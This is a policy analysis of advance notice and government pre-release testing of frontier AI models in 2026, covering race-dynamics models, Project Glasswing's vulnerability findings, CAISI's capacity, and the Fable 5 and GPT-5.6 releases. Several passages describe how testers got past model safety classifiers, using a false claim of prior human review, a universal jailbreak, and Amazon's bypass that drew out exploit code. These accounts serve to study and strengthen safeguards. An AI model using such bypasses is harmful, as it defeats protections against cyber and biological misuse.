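The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), agrees that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only but wants a different remedy. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it asks Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and the right to go to court. It objects to a president using such a power in secret and without limits.

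Some critics also worry that voluntary notice will lead to licensing. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reproduces a post in which Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, called the order a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". Supporters of stronger rules expect the same progression. Belfield suggested in 2024 that the duty to tell governments about large training runs could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval, as with rocket launches. Hassabis's plan deliberately moves from voluntary review to compulsory tests. Whether this progression is a reason for or against starting with notice depends on whether requiring approval would be good.

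#### Favoured companies and excluded ones

The government could use its say in who gets early access to reward its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration deciding, just before an election, that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that a company whose revenue depends on officials' goodwill might agree to change what its model says if they asked. These predictions rely on the administration's treatment of Anthropic, and a single dispute can't show how officials would treat a dozen companies.

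There is better evidence that officials have told some companies more than others. In September 2026 more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the testing framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Officials had shown it to a selected group of technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. A company that knows the terms can plan its launch around them, while its smaller competitors have to guess. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on 13 October, and asked whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, notice to the US government could reduce notice to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

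How much this harms small developers depends on what the framework covers. If it applies only to closed models at the state of the art, as Nolan reported, most small companies would have nothing to submit. They would still be at a disadvantage if early partners were mainly large firms.

Many open-weight developers object to staged release. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and released the company's latest model openly, according to TechCentral. If everyone gets a model on the same day, no official decides which hospital or software company gets it first, and anyone can inspect it. In the simulation by Landolt and colleagues, however, attackers kept their advantage when both sides got a better model at once. But the simulation doesn't include the defenders Tang's argument is about, those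 whom a selective scheme leaves out.

#### Slowing one country

Sacks also makes a geopolitical argument. In a June interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), he said, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," and "every month counts." If he is right about the lead, a 90-day delay would use up a third to a half of it, and a 30-day delay a ninth to a sixth.

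But a 30-day review doesn't necessarily delay a launch by 30 days. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks welcomed the cut from 90 days because developers could now take part without delaying their models. They can avoid a delay if the government tests the model while they are still doing their own final checks. If officials insist on a finished model, as they reportedly prefer, more of the review time is added to the launch schedule.

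Delaying a public release also doesn't necessarily delay research, because a developer can normally keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. However, the reported limit on employees' access during the review could slow research too. One Lawfare writer thought Sacks had overreacted even to the 90-day draft, which the writer considered about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be.

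### How knowing about a rival can make a race less safe

A more theoretical objection is that information about a competitor's progress can itself be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known version in *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013.

In their model, $n$ teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of $c - s$ wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ teams don't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

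Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. It will therefore cut corners and overtake whenever $s$ is greater than $\Delta / e$. The leader can see this, and chooses the highest safety level at which its rival won't bother:

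$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With $e = 0.5$, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of $s = 0.2$, which gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The race becomes dangerous when both teams know that it is close.

The paper compares this with two situations in which teams know less. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

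$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{1 + (n-1)e}\right)$$

and if teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{ne}\right)$$

For two teams with $e = 0.5$, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster when $\mu = 1$ | Disaster when $\mu = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
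| Only its own | $2c/3$ | 56% | 8% |
| Everyone's | $2\Delta$ | 42% | 16% |

A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither, but in practice a developer knows roughly how good its own model is. Notifying a competitor moves the race from the table's second row to its third. This doubles the risk at $\mu = 3$, because strong teams that would have been careful discover that they are nearly tied, but lowers it at $\mu = 1$, because a weak team that happens to be well ahead learns that it can slow down.

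Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a similarly mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They drop the assumption that the team in front always wins. In their model, better performance raises the chance of winning, and the decisiveness of the race determines by how much. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning about a rival's capability reduces uncertainty, which can make both sides more careful, but it can also reveal that the race is close and lead both to cut back on safety.

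How far this applies to advance notice depends on who receives the notice. If a developer tells CAISI about a model in confidence, its competitors learn nothing unless someone leaks the information. Information is more likely to spread once a model reaches trusted partners, some of which may also do business with a rival developer. Even then, a competitor may learn little that it couldn't work out from published test scores. The theoretical models are also very simple. Each team chooses its safety level once, there is a single prize, and no government can step in. They show that the effect is possible, but nobody has measured it among AI companies.

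### Notice between rivals builds confidence

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that rival states all want to avoid an accidental war. A human commander can usually follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," but an autonomous drone follows its programming even when the situation has changed, and the other side may take its actions as deliberate.

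Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. States could tell each other about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas, consult through their militaries when something went wrong, and perhaps set up a hotline. A rival can compare what a drone does with what its owner said it would do, even without inspecting its code, and over time it would learn whether to believe the notices.

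They call such measures useful but "not a panacea". States drop rules that put them at too great a disadvantage in war, and the United States and China still have incidents at sea and in the air despite agreements meant to prevent them. Cooperation on safety can also strengthen a rival by helping it learn to test its military AI properly, which makes its weapons work better.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab extended the idea to commercial AI. Participants from companies, universities and think tanks argued that voluntary measures suit AI because governments can agree on them quickly and change them as the technology changes. They also argued that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so rivals could share test methods without revealing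 what makes their models good.

The workshop recommended crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published documentation for models, ways to trace AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. It did not recommend advance notice of a release or a test. Its participants support the general approach, but the case for notifying a rival government before a dangerous test has to rest on the comparison with missile launches and military exercises. AI complicates that comparison because companies hold most of the information, so a government can pass on only what its companies have told it.

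The race models concern information about who is ahead, so they don't rule out notice between rivals that reveals little about capabilities. Notice that an American company will test a hacking agent on Tuesday, with a number to call if it strays, would reveal almost nothing about who is ahead, whereas disclosing that the agent can now break into well-defended networks would reveal a great deal. Governments could reduce the risk of a misunderstanding by sharing the test date and contact number without disclosing what the agent can do.

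### The facts in dispute

People who hold different views sometimes want the same thing. Amodei, Londoño and the Center for American Progress all want Congress to write the rules, though Londoño wants them to constrain officials more than developers. Much of the remaining disagreement is about these questions of fact:

1. How much harm can defenders prevent in the weeks that notice gives them, and can they do it without access to the model? If the answer is very little, notice doesn't buy useful time even when every developer gives it.
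2. Do developers change a release because of what a recipient tells them, when that recipient can't legally stop them? Each case in which they do weakens the argument that only approval power matters.
3. Do the developers whose models are most dangerous take part? A scheme that all the careful companies join and one reckless company ignores might look successful until the reckless company releases its model.
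4. When a developer agrees to a request, is it responding to the information or to the fear of export controls? If it is fear, then Londoño is right that the scheme works as a licence, and its supporters are crediting notice with the effects of power.
5. Do officials give some companies better terms, earlier information or quicker reviews for political reasons?
6. How many days does a review add to a launch, and does that delay reduce a country's lead or only postpone its sales?
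7. Do competitors learn anything from notice about how close they are, and do they cut safety testing as a result?
8. Would a rival government believe a notice about an AI test, and would it hold back in a crisis because of it?

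## Can defenders and governments act in the time given?

Advance notice is useful only if the necessary work can be done before release. Officials have to test the model, decide what to do about the results and warn the right people. Software makers have to write fixes, and the people who run the software have to install them. If this takes longer than the notice period, officials know about the danger sooner, but most systems are still exposed on release day.

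### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that testing takes 10 days, the decision takes 3 and writing the fixes takes 15, one after the other, so that installation starts after 28 days. From then on, half of the systems that still lack the fixes get them every 20 days. If the lead time is $T$ days, the share of systems patched when the public gets the model is

$$S(T) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le 28 \\ 1 - 2^{-(T-28)/20} & \text{if } T > 28 \end{cases}$$

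Lead times of 14, 30 and 90 days were each proposed at some point for the American executive order. The trusted partners' early use is added to the government's 30 days, so a 30-day partner phase would bring the total to 60 days. The last two columns each change one assumption.

| Lead time | Patched on release day | If preparation takes 20 days instead of 28 | If half the remaining systems are patched every 10 days instead of 20 |
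|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 7% | 29% | 13% |
| 60 days | 67% | 75% | 89% |
| 90 days | 88% | 91% | 99% |

With 30 days' notice, preparation takes almost all the time, so testing and writing fixes faster helps more than installing them faster. With 60 or 90 days, faster installation helps more.

The 60-day figure assumes that software makers start on fixes while only the government has the model. If they learn nothing until they get the model as trusted partners on day 30, they finish the fixes on day 45, and only 41 per cent of systems have them on day 60. Officials can therefore waste much of the government's 30 days by keeping their findings to themselves. Having independent research centres check the government's assessments would also take time, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) acknowledges in proposing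 it. In the example, three more days of checking would reduce the 30-day figure to zero.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers can fix the first flaw while testers are still looking for the tenth. But it is too optimistic in assuming that every system eventually gets the fix. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, told TechTarget (*First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*) that a released patch also gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. Anyone who is slow to install the patch may therefore be in more danger than before its release.

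### Project Glasswing

The closest real case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water and health care sectors.

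On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The first partners therefore had a head start of 63 days, and the new ones a week at most. Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public didn't get the full hacking ability and the partners kept some of their advantage.

Glasswing gave defenders the model as well as notice, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. If defenders struggled to act in time even with this help, notice alone would probably have achieved less.

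#### What the partners found

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which delivers much of the web's content, found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so the evidence that they acted in time consists of examples like these and Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox.

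#### What happened to open-source software

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and has published running totals for that work. The May figures on reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the company's page. The November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

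| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

"Patched" means that the maintainers had released a fix. Anthropic points out that users may not have installed it.

The 12 per cent is a little unfair to maintainers, who received many of the 5,087 reports only recently. But by November they had known about the flaws reported by 22 May for at least 164 days. They had patched at most 39 per cent of those flaws, assuming all 629 patches were for them. The true figure could be somewhat different, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly and has since removed duplicates from its totals.

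The first of two bottlenecks is that people have to check that each flaw is real before maintainers hear about it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It has also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without the outside check, which saves Anthropic time but leaves the maintainers to do the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, accepted 6 as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other 9, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

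The second bottleneck is the maintainers' time. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, close to the 15 days in the worked example. But in May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably covers the ones that were patched quickly. Companies working on their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans software with a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

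#### The critics' counts

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 of those were new since September. Over roughly the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the ledger hides a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, but Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two.

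Garrity also noticed that findings marked as duplicates had jumped from 2 to 1,670, and he seems to have misread this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of the company's own findings. Garrity's earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), gives better evidence for his worry. It counts 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the head start made no difference to those flaws.

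The same post reported that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers, who know how people use their software, gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. The count of more than 10,000 serious flaws at partner companies may also fall when engineers look closely, though companies checking their own code may have been stricter from the start.

#### Did the partners need the new model?

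Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. On an index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits, so Epoch AI was confident that Mythos was a real jump in that ability.

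It was less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on finding flaws also rose sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl, which developers had already searched with several AI tools.

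If this is right, notice alone could do more than the Glasswing comparison suggests. Software makers who heard in January that a much better hacking model was coming in April could have started searching for vulnerabilities with the tools they had. They would have lacked Mythos's lower rate of false alarms, which matters because people's time is the bottleneck.

It is harder to tell whether all this prevented attacks. VulnCheck attributed 442 published flaws to Anthropic by November and knew of attackers exploiting only 2. Garrity concludes that the flaws are of little use to attackers. The low number could equally mean that the patches came in time, or that attackers haven't tried to use the flaws yet.

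#### The government in April

The federal government responded more slowly than the companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as "largely unprepared" for Mythos despite more than a year of warnings that such abilities were coming. In the days after the announcement, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA still had no access to Mythos. Two months after the announcement, the June order gave CISA and the Treasury specific jobs, which suggests that officials had recognized the problem.

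### What deadlines do in ordinary software security

Security researchers have given software makers a form of advance notice for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details later, whether or not a patch exists. The usual deadline, which Anthropic follows, is 90 days after discovery. If a patch comes sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it.

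There is reasonable evidence that publishing software flaws puts pressure on makers to fix them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, 2010) estimates that publication raised the probability of a maker releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. The study used records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It was observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

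Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' software, reported 376 flaws under a 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The software's makers fixed 351 of them, or 93 per cent. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it can't explain the speed-up, and Project Zero had no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline.

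Glasswing's record is much worse, although Anthropic's policy has the same deadline. The 90-day deadline had passed by 20 August for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The dashboard figures that Garrity cited in early September showed 421 patches, so maintainers had patched at most 26 per cent of those 1,596 flaws. Project Zero averaged about ten reports a month, mostly to large companies with paid security teams, whereas Anthropic sent more than 1,500 in a few months, mostly to projects with few staff. A deadline seems to work when the recipient has staff to fix the flaws and not too many reports at once.

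Notice of an AI release is in some ways a weaker prompt to act than any of these. A Project Zero report describes one flaw, usually with a demonstration, so the recipient knows what to fix. A developer's message that a model good at hacking will come out in 30 days doesn't identify any flaw, and it allows a third as much time as the report does. To make it more like an ordinary disclosure, someone has to run the model against particular software and send the maintainers the results, preferably after checking them.

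### What government testers found and companies fixed

Developers can also use the time before release to improve the model's own safeguards. The best public record of this is from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testing of the company's classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. The testers tried several versions before Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. They found that material could get past an early version if it came with a false claim that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. They also devised a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many different requests.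 Anthropic decided that patching this one method wouldn't be enough and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the programs that monitored users. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product, fixed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its classifiers. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger at the end.

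Here, early access led fairly clearly to changed safeguards. But the accounts come from the companies, which chose the examples, and neither company lists any finding it decided not to fix. The testers also had help that real attackers wouldn't have, so some of the flaws might never have mattered. Still, with that help they found in weeks what might have taken an outsider much longer.

Neither record suggests that a short window before launch is enough. The UK work began about two months before the first of the two releases. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped it understand how the system worked, but it found two flaws only later, while probing the public version. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Both companies concluded that ongoing collaboration finds more than a single test before release.

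The testers' contribution also seems to vary by country. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies left out, perhaps because the findings were classified.

### How much CAISI can test

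In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The preceding sentence in the announcement covers tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total may include all three. NIST didn't break the total down or say how many evaluations found a problem, how many led a developer to change something, or how long they took. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI finished about two a month. That is a respectable pace for a small office, but it doesn't show whether CAISI could thoroughly test one covered frontier model in 10 days.

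CAISI has little money for this work. Congress gives it $10 million a year. IFP put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers. Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

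IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a basic version of the work the administration has assigned to it, and $84 million to do all of it. The basic version would include core tests of new American and foreign models for hacking, biological and other serious risks. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos came out. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

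Money alone wouldn't solve the hiring problem. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that federal salaries are capped at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay, and that federal hiring is slow. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director after four days, the next one resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

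The NSA and other agencies also have a part in the new framework, so CAISI's limits don't apply to the whole government. But the government's track record at the decision step is poor. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department acted in June, and that the results had little influence on the decision. If so, the worked example's 3 days for a decision may be about right, but the 10 days of testing before it may not have informed the decision at all.

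The results don't reach many people, either. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, according to Transformer. In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports of that instruction and urged that CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November the centre was still not publishing, ABC News reported. A hospital or a small software maker would learn what the government had found only if officials told it privately or if it was a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for becoming one. Without them, an organisation can't arrange its staff and security checks in advance to qualify.

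### Biological risk

The worked example doesn't apply to biological weapons, because people's bodies can't be patched like software. Most of the work that fits into the time before release is on the model. If testers find that a model gives useful help with a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to get round, the developer can strengthen them. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, that change reaches every user at once, without the slow installation step. The UK work with OpenAI is therefore a better guide than Glasswing. It took about three months from the first tests to the release of GPT-5.

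Preparation outside the company is harder. In a few weeks, officials could ask firms that sell custom DNA to check suspicious orders more closely, tell public-health laboratories what to watch for, and check existing stocks of drugs. These steps might catch an attack earlier or make it less deadly, but they leave people susceptible to the pathogen. Better vaccines, monitoring and protective equipment take months or years, so work on them would have to start from a general expectation that such models are coming. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* counts OpenAI's July 2025 biodefence meeting of government researchers and non-profits as a useful step towards such early preparation. The initiative, which also works on biological security, wants continuous monitoring as well, rather than a single check.

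### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer can issue a better version but can't make people use it, so a one-day fix like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT Agent would protect only those who chose to install it. All the testing and repair has to happen before release, which makes lead time more valuable for these models than for others.

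Governments get the least advance notice of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's announced agreements don't include any Chinese company, so they give it no access to those companies' models before release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

Defenders may still get a different kind of warning if one company announces a model months before others release similar ones. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If a downloadable model of that kind appeared 6 to 12 months after Mythos Preview, defenders would have had about 180 to 365 days since the April announcement. With the invented numbers above, even 180 days would be enough to patch more than 99 per cent of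 systems. In reality, 209 days after the announcement, maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and it had yet to report most of the rest. The lead time didn't help with flaws that nobody had the staff to check and fix.

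## Did notice change the releases of 2026?

Advance notice probably changed one of the year's main releases. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 to the US government about a month before launch, officials asked for a limited release, and OpenAI agreed. The government also seems to have seen Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 early, but it intervened only after the model was public, because of a weakness Amazon had found. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic decided themselves to hold back models, both citing their own safety standards.

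### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes a shorter window, in which Anthropic gave the government a preview shortly after the executive order of 2 June. That would leave a week at most before launch. Neither account gives the day access began or the hours that government testers worked. But both say that officials had the model before the public did,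 so Anthropic probably did give notice.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials had asked Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico. The White House spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials and argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

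Anthropic received an export control order at 5.21 that afternoon that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days without access for its users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the standoff as lasting two weeks.

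#### Why early testing didn't settle the matter

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much the weakness mattered. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers in Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Because of this safety margin, someone who tricks the classifiers may get only an answer that would have been safe to give anyway.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) puts Amazon's technique in this category. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three of them, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Eight could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

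Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but other companies and the government could check the results on the same models. aicentral's *Reauthorized* reports that this evidence persuaded the Commerce Department to lift the order. Officials had less evidence on 12 June. They had learned that one team had got past the safeguards within two days of release, and they may have feared that others would soon get further.

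Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that people would probably find narrow ways round Fable's. So the government had a general warning of this kind of weakness, but there was no agreed way to judge how serious a particular one was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
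- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker public models can do the same thing. Testers who had agreed on such a scale before launch could have told officials which findings would justify stopping a release.

#### What the order changed

Anthropic built a new classifier after the order, so early notice doesn't explain it. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Amazon's report might have been enough to prompt the fix, since developers often repair such weaknesses without a legal order. The order probably made the work more urgent, and it gave the government a say in when Fable came back.

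The effect on harm was probably small. If eight other models could do what Fable did, switching Fable off did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic has reported no more serious use of the technique, though it might have missed some.

Politics may also explain how the dispute went. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and has often spoken publicly about AI risks, and aicentral reports that both had made the administration hostile. Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, took over as lead negotiator. According to aicentral, multiple reports credited the change with moving the talks from politics to technical review. If those reports are right, the models might have come back sooner with a different negotiator from the start.

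TechCentral considered whether Hassabis's plan for a review of up to 30 days would have prevented the shutdown. Under that plan, testers would have checked Fable against a published standard, and Anthropic would have fixed flaws found later through an organised process. But the government would still have had its export control powers, and Anthropic already seems to have given officials early access. Agreed rules for what happens after a finding might have helped more than a longer review.

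### GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June after previewing it with the government for about a month, Axios reported. That was close to the 30 days of early access that the executive order allows, although officials hadn't yet written the testing framework. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had also met White House officials in early June. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 2 July the government and the companies were still negotiating benchmarks and timelines for new models, and who should have access to them at home and abroad.

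About 20 companies had access at the limited launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with the government, which gave feedback. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

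Notice clearly preceded a change in how OpenAI released the model, but it's harder to say how many of the 13 days the government caused. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for starting small. One was the government's request. The other was that the company's tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, so it wanted stronger safeguards and a phased release.

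OpenAI also had testing left to do. It had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and Roytburg and Nolan report that human testers would continue for another two weeks before the full launch. The limited release lasted almost exactly that long, so OpenAI might have kept GPT-5.6 from the general public until about 9 July anyway. Or it might have planned the human tests to fit a delay it already expected.

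The government's clearest effect was on the customer list, because OpenAI wouldn't have needed officials' feedback on its partners without the request. OpenAI has not described changing any safeguard because of what officials found during the 13 days.

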